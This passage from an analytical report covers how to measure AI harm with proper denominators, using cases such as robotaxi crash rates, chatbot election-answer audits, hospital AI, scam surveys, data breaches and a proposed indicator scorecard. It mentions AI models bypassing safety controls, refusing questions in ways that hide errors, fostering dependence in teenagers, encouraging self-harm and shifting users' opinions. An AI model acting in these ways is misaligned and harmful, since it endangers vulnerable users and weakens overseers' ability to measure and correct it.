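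- every output of an AI model, such as a risk score, whether or not anyone sees it;
- every AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds;
- every patient encounter in which an AI system is active in any way.

The choice can change the rate a hundredfold. Suppose errors involving AI harm 50 patients in a large hospital in one year:

| Denominator | Number in the year | Harm rate per 100,000 |
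|---|---|---|
| AI outputs | 5,000,000 | 1 |
| AI-assisted decisions | 200,000 | 25 |
| Patient encounters involving AI | 50,000 | 100 |

The rate per output is the easiest to distort. If the hospital set its software to update every risk score six times as often, outputs could rise to 30 million and the rate could fall by five-sixths, even though the same 50 patients were harmed. A rate per encounter avoids this problem, but it counts a visit in which AI drafted a letter the same as one in which AI suggested the diagnosis.

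The rate per AI-assisted decision is probably the most useful, because it counts the moments when AI could have changed a patient's care. Most electronic health records don't flag these decisions, though Santoro thinks better logging could fix that. The denominator also omits cases where a system should have given a warning but didn't, such as a missed heart attack, because the clinician had no recommendation to respond to.

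An average can also hide large differences between patients. An overall rate of 25 harms per 100,000 decisions could mean a rate of 15 for four-fifths of patients and 65 for the rest. Santoro therefore wants hospitals to break down the denominator by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

Hospitals also have trouble counting AI-related harms, the numerator of the rate. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, Economou of Duke Health, an American hospital system that manages more than 100 algorithms, says there is "no standard way to consistently detect when AI contributed to a safety event". Until hospitals can detect this, a low rate of AI-related harm may only mean that staff rarely recognise it.

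### Crashes per million miles

The best harm rates in AI are for self-driving cars. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Researchers can divide the number of crashes by the miles the cars drove and compare the result with the rate for human drivers.

*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. The researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and irrelevant events, such as crashes with the automation switched off, which left 736 crashes. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, and the researchers judged that an ordinary driver would have reported only 22 percent of these crashes to the police.

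Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million miles. That was 68 percent below the human rate for the same cities, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million. If such crashes also made up 22 percent of Waymo's driverless crash reports, counting every report would have given a rate of nearly 6 per million and made the cars look about 50 percent more dangerous than human drivers.

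Waymo also publishes its own comparisons. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed paper by the company's researchers, covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
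|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The figures imply that Waymo had about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but even three times as many would be far below 58. The insurers' institute found 81 percent fewer injury crashes in its own study, which makes Waymo's similar figure more credible.

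Waymo raises the human injury rate in its benchmark to account for the estimated 32 percent of crashes that people don't report to the police. This is a national estimate, based partly on a telephone survey, and the true share may differ in the cities where Waymo operates. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower.

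Crash risk also depends on the streets. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so an average across cities depends on where the cars drive most. Waymo leaves motorways out of the benchmark and adjusts it for the parts of each city its cars use, but the adjustment requires a statistical model. The result also depends on which crashes are counted. In San Francisco, the institute found only 35 percent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, while Waymo's later data show 90 percent fewer injury crashes there.

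Another objection is that the average driver is too easy a standard, because the average includes drunk and exhausted people and cars without modern safety features. A city deciding whether to license robotaxis may care more about how they compare with sober professional drivers in new cars. Those drivers would need an injury crash rate below a fifth of the average to match Waymo's, according to the company's figures. Some might achieve this, but the benchmark can't show it because it doesn't separate them from other drivers.

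These results apply only to Waymo. The national rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. The institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, two other robotaxi companies, but couldn't tell which was safer without their mileage. Regulators could easily fix this by requiring every company to report the miles it drives.

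California already requires companies that test self-driving cars there to report their miles every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used the state's records to check the news-based AI Incident Database. Monthly totals in the two sources were only weakly correlated, at 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. Using California's mileage, they also found that the number of incidents was roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024 while the rate per million miles fell, though the decline was small enough to be chance.

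### Testing a sample of answers

A chatbot's wrong answers rarely produce a crash report or a police file. Researchers can still estimate how often they occur by asking a set of questions and checking every answer, a method called audit sampling. The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number checked, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing or reporting the harm. With a random sample of 1,000 answers, researchers can estimate an error rate of 14 percent to within about two percentage points.

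*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports one such audit, which covered seven chatbots and AI search tools before the American midterm elections of November 2026. Gardner founded the nonprofit that commissioned the research. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote stated a fact that was wrong or outdated. In 5.9 percent, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

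The average combines products with very different error rates. On voting questions, Anthropic's Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The typical voter's risk of getting such an answer therefore depends on how often people use each chatbot. If voters asked ChatGPT nine questions for every one they asked Claude, about 12 percent of the answers would be wrong or outdated, compared with about 22 percent if they asked the two equally often.

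The companies disputed some of the findings. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, where the company said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on Claude's website. Auditors should test the version the public uses, since a chatbot may behave differently through a developer interface.

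The choice of questions matters just as much. The researchers used Google's most common search suggestions word for word, which is more realistic than making questions up. But people may ask a chatbot longer questions than they type into a search engine. The audit also covered 63 closely fought races, and a chatbot that does well on those could do worse elsewhere. Deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places vary by state, county or precinct, according to States United's *AI and Elections*.

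Other audits of election answers found very different rates, partly because they defined failure differently. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports on an audit that collected 400 responses from each of six models to questions about ten states. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI audit that asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on politics and other news.

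| Audit | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gardner, October | A wrong or outdated fact about how to vote | 13.9% |
| Gardner, October | A mistake about how to vote that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| ISD, September | Incomplete, unclear, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| ISD, September | Outdated or inaccurate, and so potentially misleading | 12% |
| Forum AI, May | At least one factual error about elections | Nearly 36% |
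| Forum AI, May | A failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

A government could cite 90 percent to make chatbots look dangerous, while a company could cite 5.9 percent to make them look safe. To show a trend, an auditor would have to use the same definition, questions and products each time. Even then, developers could train their models on questions they had seen, so some questions would need to stay secret.

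Refusals can also distort the error rate. If a chatbot that gives 14 wrong answers per 100 questions starts refusing half of all questions at random, it will give about 7 wrong answers per 100, but its remaining answers will be no more reliable and 50 questions will go unanswered. In Gardner's audit, 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. Auditors should therefore report refusals alongside errors.

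An error rate also doesn't measure how many people see the errors. In a week sampled before mid-October, about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was more than 5 percent on Election Day. Even if chatbots were no less accurate that day, the share of conversations containing a wrong answer about voting could have been roughly ten times as large, with little time left to correct the errors.

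Wrong answers also don't always do harm. If a million people each asked how to vote and 5.9 percent got a misleading answer, 59,000 would be at risk, but many would check elsewhere or already know the correct date. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that about one in eight British voters used chatbots for information around the 2024 election, and found little evidence that chatbots made people less informed. The study measured knowledge of political issues, so it doesn't show how many Americans missed a deadline two years later. Researchers would have to track voters to find that out.

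Audits could also measure harm from hiring software. An investigator could send an employer pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or age, then compare how often the software rejects each version. The denominator would be the number of applications sent, so the investigator would not need to know how many decisions the software makes nationwide.

### Asking people about harm

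Surveys can count harm that victims never reported. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, for example, asks people about offences they have experienced, whether or not they went to the police. An AI harm survey could work the same way, with the number of people interviewed as the denominator of the rate.

Suppose interviewers ask 10,000 adults whether anyone used an AI-generated voice or video to cheat them out of money in the past year, and 50, or 0.5 percent, say yes. In a country with 40 million adults, that suggests about 200,000 victims, with a range of about 145,000 to 255,000 after allowing for sampling error. If 10 of the 50 had gone to the police, the estimated share of victims who reported the fraud would be roughly 20 percent. The minister in the earlier example needed this kind of estimate, and the correction for unreported car crashes comes partly from the same method.

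But victims can't always tell whether AI was involved. Some won't realise that the voice on the phone was artificial, and others may blame AI for an ordinary scam. If only 2 in every 1,000 people who had not suffered an AI scam said yes by mistake, they would account for about 20 of the 50 positive answers. The true number of victims could then be closer to 120,000. Such errors matter most for rare harms, where a few mistaken answers can outnumber the real cases. Surveys also miss harm that people never notice, such as rejection by a biased hiring system.

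Surveys of organisations can also produce rates, as Stanford and McKinsey's survey on AI incidents did. Such surveys would be more useful if they asked what happened in each incident, how many people it affected and what those people lost.

Governments that already survey AI use could add a few questions about harm at little extra cost. The answers would show what share of users, and of the population as a whole, had been harmed. For fraud and fake images, the survey would also have to include people who don't use AI, because they can be victims too.

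### Fraud and child abuse imagery

Police forces already record fraud, and hotlines receive reports of child abuse images. To turn these records into statistics on AI, someone must decide in each case whether the offender used AI. If police added a box for AI to their fraud form, the official count of AI fraud could go from zero to thousands in a year without any change in how criminals worked. Police might still miss a fraudster who used a chatbot to write a convincing email, because the email would show no clear sign that AI wrote it.

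People want a measure of AI fraud so badly that a count of reported cases can be mistaken for a measure of how common it is. Abraham and colleagues recount that a blog post from the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. The fraud may well be that common, but a collection of reported cases can't establish it.

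No one records how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues tried to construct a denominator from the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. After adjusting for this and for public interest in deepfakes, they found a lasting rise in reported incidents from March 2022, whereas the unadjusted number didn't surge until 2023. But many people can use a tool without marking it as a favourite on GitHub, and one criminal can use it thousands of times. The researchers accept that their results describe how reporting relates to the availability of tools and do not measure risk.

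For fraud, population is a better denominator, and governments already have that figure. Losses to AI scams per 100,000 adults would show how much the public suffers, as burglary rates do. They would not show how often people misuse AI tools, but a minister doesn't need to know that to decide how much to spend on protecting pensioners.

A rate per use would be misleading for child abuse imagery. If people used image generators to make billions more harmless pictures, the share that depicted abuse would fall, but no child would be safer. The number of images is also a poor measure, because one offender with a generator could make 10,000 in a weekend. Counting the offenders, or the identifiable children whose likenesses appear in the images, would be more informative. Both counts depend on how hard police, companies and hotlines look, and as generators improve, it becomes harder to tell whether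 a picture shows a real event.

### Japan's data breaches

Japan has good official statistics on data breaches, but they don't show what role AI played. Companies must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June 2026, then 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports 303 for all of September.

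The number of reports per day was therefore about five times as high in early October as in September, and at least eight times as high as in spring. Growth in the number of Japanese companies is unlikely to explain such a sudden increase, so the missing denominator matters less here than usual. Between April and mid-October, the breaches exposed about 260 million personal records, roughly twice Japan's population, because many people's data leaked more than once.

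Many of the attackers probably used AI, which is good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, but the commission's figures don't separate attacks that used AI from others. At the spring pace, companies would have reported at most about 105 breaches in 16 days, and in early October they reported at least 725 more than that. Attributing all the extra reports to AI would be a mistake. One attack on a cloud provider can lead to reports from many of its customers, so the number of attacks may have risen much less than the number of reports. Companies may also have reported more breaches because they were more aware of their duty to do so.

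The commission could estimate how many of the 830 breaches involved AI by investigating a random sample. If experts examined 100 and found signs of AI in 60, the estimate for all 830 would be about 500, give or take 80. This would probably be an underestimate, since attackers can use AI without leaving traces. It would still be a much better basis for policy than an impression that "many" of the cases involved AI.

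Xinhua notes that the series leaves out financial and telecommunications firms. News On Japan's *Nearly 30% of Large Japanese Companies Report Data Leaks* describes an October survey by the research firm Teikoku Databank, in which nearly one in three large companies reported an actual or suspected leak. Unlike the commission's count, the survey gives a share of companies, but it includes suspected leaks and is no more informative about AI than the count.

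### Which method suits which harm

The table lists the most practical of these methods for each kind of harm. Several rows describe what a government could measure with existing techniques, even where no regular series exists yet.

| Harm | Data source | Denominator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car crashes | Mandatory crash reports | Miles driven | Most companies don't publish mileage, and the human benchmark needs corrections |
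| Wrong chatbot answers | Audit of sampled answers | Answers checked | Test questions may not match real ones, and not every error does harm |
| Harm to patients | Hospital safety reports and health records | AI-assisted decisions | Hospitals often can't tell when AI contributed |
| Biased hiring | Matched test applications | Applications sent | Covers only the employers and systems tested |
| AI scams | Population survey, checked against police records | Adults interviewed | Victims may not know whether the scammer used AI |
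| AI-generated child abuse imagery | Police and hotline records | Number of children in the population | The count depends on how hard investigators look |
| Data breaches | Mandatory company reports | Companies covered by the duty | AI's share is unknown, and one attack can produce many reports |

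## When do harm measures mislead?

A low harm figure can mean that a country is safe, but it can also mean that the country has been lucky, that officials are counting the wrong harms, or that people have learned not to report harm. When harm does fall, the government's policy may not be the reason. A government that judged itself by harm alone could therefore be misled as badly as one that judged itself by adoption, although most of these problems have partial remedies.

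### Five years without a disaster

A government that has recorded no AI disasters, such as a failure that blacks out a whole region, in five years has little evidence that the risk is low. By the rule of three, if an event has not happened in n independent trials, its probability per trial could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence.

The 3 comes from finding the highest event probability at which a clean record is still plausible. If the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p is 0.003, for example, 1,000 trials pass without an event about 5 percent of the time.

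*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had yet to see a particular complication, for cases where n is above 30. If each day counts as a trial, five years meet that condition with an n of about 1,826. The upper limit is then 3/1,826 per day, or about 0.6 disasters a year, so the government's clean record is compatible with a disaster every 20 months. To show with the same confidence that disasters happen less than once a century, the government would need 300 years without one.

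Counting disasters is also a slow way to detect bad policy. If a government's policies tripled the expected number of disasters from one to three per decade, there would still be a 22 percent chance of five years without one.

The rule assumes independent events and a constant probability, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook. AI fits neither assumption well. Thousands of organisations may rely on the same model, so one flaw could make many systems fail at once. Developers also replace their models often, and a clean record with the old models is weak evidence about the new ones.

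Some statisticians think the rule is too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that the pessimism compounds when several risks are combined. Suppose a government tracks ten kinds of disaster and has seen none of them in five years. The rule's upper limit for each kind is 0.6 events a year, and the ten limits add up to 6. But the ten kinds together have also produced no events, so the rule's limit for the total is still 0.6.

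*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information instead of a count of zero alone, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". For AI, that information includes test results and what engineers know about how a system fails, but there may not be enough of it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which proposes a way to compare AI harm between two periods, warns against treating missing data as an absence of harm and lets assessors withhold a verdict.

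### Warnings that come before the harm

A lagging indicator counts harm already done, while a leading indicator gives warning before it happens. Near misses are useful leading indicators because they are more common than disasters. Suppose AI tools on a power grid have 10 near misses a year and one in 50 turns into a blackout. The operator can then expect a blackout every five years. If better controls cut near misses to 2 a year, the operator would notice fairly soon, but confirming that blackouts had fallen to one every 25 years could take decades.

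Counting near misses works only if they remain as likely to turn into blackouts and staff keep reporting them. Comparing countries would also require a shared definition of an incident, and recent laws tend to define incidents more narrowly than the databases do, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out.

Capability tests can give even earlier warning, because they examine what an AI system could help someone do before anyone is known to have done it. One fear is that chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons, which harm measures would show only after an attack. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this fear with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading AI models, run without the usual safety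 classifiers, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without it, though the difference could be due to chance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. They combined the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

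The trial provided information that an incident database could not have. It is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not transform the average novice's abilities, and it suggests why. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

But the trial can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. So few people finished that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether AI helps people obtain materials or set up a lab. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and companies have since released much stronger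 models. A government that treated the result as permanent evidence of safety would be making the same mistake as one reassured by five years without an incident.

### Injury rates at BP's refineries

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Injury rates at the company's five American refineries had been improving. BP set up an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at all five.

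The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing faults that can cause fires and explosions, such as leaks, corrosion and excessive pressure, which personal safety measures like handrails do not address.

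American companies commonly report injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly a year's work for 100 employees. This is a proper harm rate with a sensible denominator. The panel accepted that BP had significantly improved personal safety. But BP had also relied mainly on injury rates to judge process safety, which those rates did not predict. The panel concluded that this had created a "false sense of confidence" that BP was dealing with the risk of a major accident.

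BP had other warnings, including two fatal incidents at Texas City in 2004. It also tracked some figures on process safety but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied. BP combined its data as reports moved up the company, so formal reports at the level of its refining and marketing business did not show each refinery separately. A national total for AI harm could hide a dangerous hospital or power company in the same way.

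The workplace safety regulator, OSHA, made a similar mistake. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that OSHA's focus on sites with high injury rates had reduced its attention to rarer catastrophes. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that OSHA had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. The board also blamed years of cost-cutting for the explosion, according to CBS News.

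A government that scores itself on total AI harm could improve its score while the country becomes more exposed to a disaster. Scams and impersonation are common, so a successful campaign against them would bring the total down quickly. The total could fall even if, during the same years, utilities gave control of the grid to AI agents that nobody had tested properly.

Giving severe incidents more weight helps only if the severity ratings measure the right thing. Abraham and colleagues gave each of 75 self-driving incidents a weight from 1 (negligible) to 50 (severe). They took the severity ratings from a database field about national security, and none of the 75 was rated severe, although people had died in well-known crashes in 2016 and 2018.

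The Baker panel recommended that BP use leading and lagging indicators designed for process safety. One leading indicator is the share of equipment overdue for inspection, and one lagging indicator is the number of unexpected leaks. Neither is perfect. For example, a valve can fail the day after it passes inspection. The panel also warned that people can become complacent and "forget to be afraid" after a long period without accidents.

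### When reporting costs points

The Baker panel thought BP's safety system probably led to under-reporting of incidents and near misses. Safety performance typically determined 30 percent of refinery employees' variable pay. The panel does not blame the bonuses for the under-reporting in its summary, but employees whose pay falls when accidents rise have a reason not to report minor ones.

A harm score would give ministers a similar incentive. Suppose hospitals make 100 harmful errors with AI in one year and report 40 of them. The health minister then publicly shames the hospitals with the most reports. The next year, hospitals make 120 errors and report 20. Reported harm has halved even though actual harm has risen by a fifth. This is Goodhart's law again, and it is more dangerous than with an adoption rate because engineers need the missing reports to fix the fault.

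Aviation regulators have found a way to encourage people to report their own mistakes. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from an American pilots' association, traces the system to the investigation of a 1974 airline crash, which revealed that people in aviation were not sharing information. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 but had the space agency NASA receive the reports, so that pilots would not have to confess to the body that could punish them. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how it works:

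1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else reports an incident or hazard to NASA.
2. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If so, it passes the report to the authorities with the names included.
3. For all other reports, NASA detaches the strip that identifies the sender and returns it as a dated receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. NASA removes anything else that could identify the people involved, then analyses the reports and publishes its findings.

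The receipt can protect the person who filed the report from penalties. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if they sent NASA a report within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the person had no other violation in the previous five years. AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to get this protection. Boldmethod, a flight-training site, says the system has received over 1.5 million reports since it began operating in 1976.

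That total also depends on how many pilots know about the protection, so it isn't a measure of danger. The programme exists to find hazards and does not replace the reports that aviation rules require.

AI regulators could copy much of this. An engineer who saw a model bypass its safety controls could report it to a body with no power to fine the company. Anonymity would be harder to guarantee because few companies build the most advanced models, so a description of the fault might reveal which company was involved. Members of the public have no licence to protect, so they would need a different reason to report.

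### Did the rule reduce the harm?

Suppose a country regulates AI lending tools, and wrongful refusals fall from 50 to 30 per 100,000 loan applications. The rule may not have caused the whole drop, because developers might have improved the software anyway. A control group helps to separate the two effects. If refusals in a similar country without the rule fell from 50 to 35, then 15 of the 20 would probably have disappeared anyway, and the rule prevented about 5.

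Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that the two countries' rates would have moved together if neither country had acted. Researchers can't prove this, but they can check whether the rates moved together in earlier years. The comparison also fails if the rule affects both countries. A lender that improves its software worldwide to satisfy one regulator reduces harm in the control country too, which makes the rule look less effective than it is.

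Without a control group, a before-and-after comparison can even show harm rising when it is falling, or the reverse. Abraham and colleagues compared recorded self-driving incidents in the six months before and after 17 events, such as new rules and fatal crashes, and found no statistically significant changes. One of the events was Cruise's suspension of its robotaxis in October 2023. Incidents in the news-based record rose afterwards because the suspension attracted so much coverage, while Cruise's collisions in official records fell to almost zero.

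They also tested 22 events related to deepfakes. They detected no change in incidents when the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, which is unsurprising because its bans did not yet apply. Incidents fell significantly after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, which they take as a sign that platforms can succeed where broad laws can't. But the database averaged less than one deepfake incident every three months in that period, so the finding rests on very few cases.

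At least one study of an AI-related law uses a control group. In April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for deepfake pornography, announced that it was shutting down because a service provider had dropped it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined what happened on three other websites.

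For each site, they built a "synthetic control" from other kinds of pornography on the same site, fitted to track deepfake activity before the bill passed. The control's later path was their estimate of what would have happened without the bill and the shutdown. Deepfake activity rose above that estimate on every site, although on one site the rise had begun before the vote.

The bill and the shutdown came so close together that the study can't separate their effects. It also doesn't subtract the posts that disappeared with MrDeepfakes, so the total across all sites may have grown less than the three sites suggest, or fallen. One site's categories include AI-generated images in general, some of which may not show a real person. The data end in September 2025, so they cover only the first months of the law, when Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no evidence that the sites were taking images down.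 Their results give good reason to doubt that passing a law is enough, but they don't show what determined enforcement would achieve.

Evidence on broader AI laws is more limited. According to *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), researchers rarely even check whether a law's specific duties apply when an AI system causes harm.

Under the EU's delayed timetable, most high-risk duties will apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, eight months before they apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Researchers could use that gap to make a better comparison, between systems that must comply and systems that don't yet have to. The two groups are very different, so a fair comparison would need several years of earlier data on both, and regulators would have to start collecting those data soon.

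Showing that a policy caused a change in adoption is as hard as showing that it caused a change in harm, so this difficulty is no reason to prefer adoption figures. Firms would have bought AI tools without a national strategy, and a minister who takes credit for a rising adoption rate needs a control group to support the claim.

### Harm without an incident

A robotaxi crash happens at a particular time and place, but other harms build up slowly across many people, and nobody can say when they happened.

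If 1,000 companies each hire one trainee fewer because AI can do the work, 1,000 young people miss out on a job. No system has malfunctioned and no company has dismissed anyone. The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers breaches of labour rights, but a lawful decision not to hire doesn't easily fit it. Statisticians can look for the effect by comparing employment in occupations where AI does much of the work with employment in those where it does little. Calling the result harm is partly a political judgment, since the same change may make services cheaper for everyone else.

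Dependence on AI companions is usually recorded only when it ends in tragedy. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) describes fictional AI characters that foster dependence among children and teenagers and, in documented cases, have led to self-harm and suicide. Suppose 2 million teenagers use such characters, 1 percent become dependent on them, and five cases reach the courts. An incident database would list five cases and omit nearly all of the 20,000 dependent teenagers. Its count would stay at five even if the number of dependent teenagers doubled, as long as no more cases reached the courts.

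Surveys that follow the same teenagers over time could reveal the other cases, but the results would be hard to interpret because lonely teenagers may be more likely to seek out an AI companion. Researchers would have to compare teenagers who were equally lonely at the start, or ask a randomly chosen group to stop using the companion for a while.

Gradual influence is even harder to detect. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that the EU's ban on manipulative AI offers limited protection against the harm chatbots can cause through personal, social interaction. It also finds that other laws often fail to protect vulnerable adults who don't have a mental illness or belong to another defined category.

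Suppose a chatbot with 10 million users raises their support for a policy from 50 to 51 percent over a year. That is 100,000 people, and probably few of them could say the chatbot had changed their mind. Researchers could randomly assign people to use that chatbot or a neutral one, then compare their opinions. A simple experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. Someone would also have to decide which changes of opinion count as harm, because a chatbot that corrects a false belief changes minds too.

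## What would a scorecard based on harm contain?

A scorecard based on harm would show how often AI seriously hurts people, who those people are, how many cases go unrecorded and how quickly the harm is remedied. Researchers have proposed ways to measure parts of this and have tried a few. But as of mid-2026 there was no agreement on how to analyse AI incidents or compare them over time, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*.

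### What researchers have proposed and tried

Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which maintains the country's measurement standards, held a meeting on measuring AI in October 2025. *Getting the Measure of AI* (Wright, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussions. Hoffmann's article announcing that summary, which has the same title, lists five principles. One is to use "system level, outcome based metrics", which she explains as a shift from measuring AI models to measuring their effects in the real world. The principle is sound, but it doesn't specify which effects to count or what to divide them by.

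The AI Incident Database and two research groups, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact, have gone further. Abraham and colleagues borrow from the way health agencies track epidemics and sort each type of AI incident into one of six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, which doesn't prove that there are none.
2. Rare occurrence: cases appear now and then, at a low rate.
3. Rapid expansion: harm grows faster than use, without effective controls.
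4. Endemic and unmitigated: harm settles at a high rate.
5. Endemic and mitigated: harm continues, but controls have made it less frequent and less severe.
6. Rare and mitigated: controls work and cases are few.

Each phase has a suggested response, from watching for early cases to mandatory reporting and audits, but assigning the phase is difficult. The researchers applied their rules to self-driving incidents twice, first using news-based records and then California's mandatory crash reports. The resulting phases matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Reading the individual news reports worked better and revealed turning points such as the arrival and exit of the robotaxi company Cruise. But the researchers did this with hindsight, and spotting a turning point as it happens would be harder.

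Under the six-phase rules, deepfakes have been "endemic and mitigated" since March 2022. Abraham and colleagues chose "unmitigated" instead, because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the risk at a structural level. Their choice is reasonable, but a minister would have preferred "mitigated". They present the phases as a way to structure expert judgment, and the phases are better suited to deciding which harms need attention than to grading governments.

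*A pragmatic classification framework*, by an overlapping team, starts from the question of how many harmful events of a given kind happen in a given period among a given group exposed in a given way. The researchers then estimate harm and exposure separately. They tried this on American chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm, combining OpenAI's published figures with estimates of how many people use chatbots.

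| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought such support | 4 million | 12 million | Tripled |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | Up by two-thirds |
| Share of conversations that went wrong | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

The researchers call this pattern "mitigating" because more people are exposed but each exposure does less harm. Allowing for errors in their estimates, they give that verdict a weight of 58.6 percent, against 9.8 percent for a worsening rate and 31.6 percent for no verdict. The totals are probably too high, because OpenAI's failure rates came from conversations it had picked as challenging, and the researchers applied them to every conversation of this kind and to other companies' chatbots.

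News records would have been little help here. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories from the OECD's monitor, one American case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The method also has limits, and the researchers could not use it to reach a conclusion about cyberattacks or deepfake scams because the data were too poor. Still, 80 percent of the 44 AI risk professionals who answered the team's questionnaire said they would apply the method themselves.

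### Seven indicators

The indicators below combine these proposals with practices from fields such as road safety and aviation. No standards body has adopted them as a set, and the publishers named are suggestions.

| Indicator | Numerator | Denominator | Source | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms per use | Serious harms in one sector | Uses in that sector, such as miles driven or AI-assisted decisions | Mandatory company reports, hospital records | Sector regulator |
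| Total harms per head | Serious harms in all sectors | Population | Official records, plus surveys for common harms | Statistics office |
| Severity | Harms at each level of severity | All recorded harms | Case files | Independent investigator |
| Who bears the harm | Harms to one group | Members of that group | Case files, surveys | Statistics office |
| Completeness of reporting | Harms found by a survey or audit that were already on record | All harms found by that survey or audit | Survey answers matched to official records | Audit office |
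| Time from report to remedy | Confirmed harms put right within 90 days | All confirmed harms | Complaint and court records | Ombudsman |
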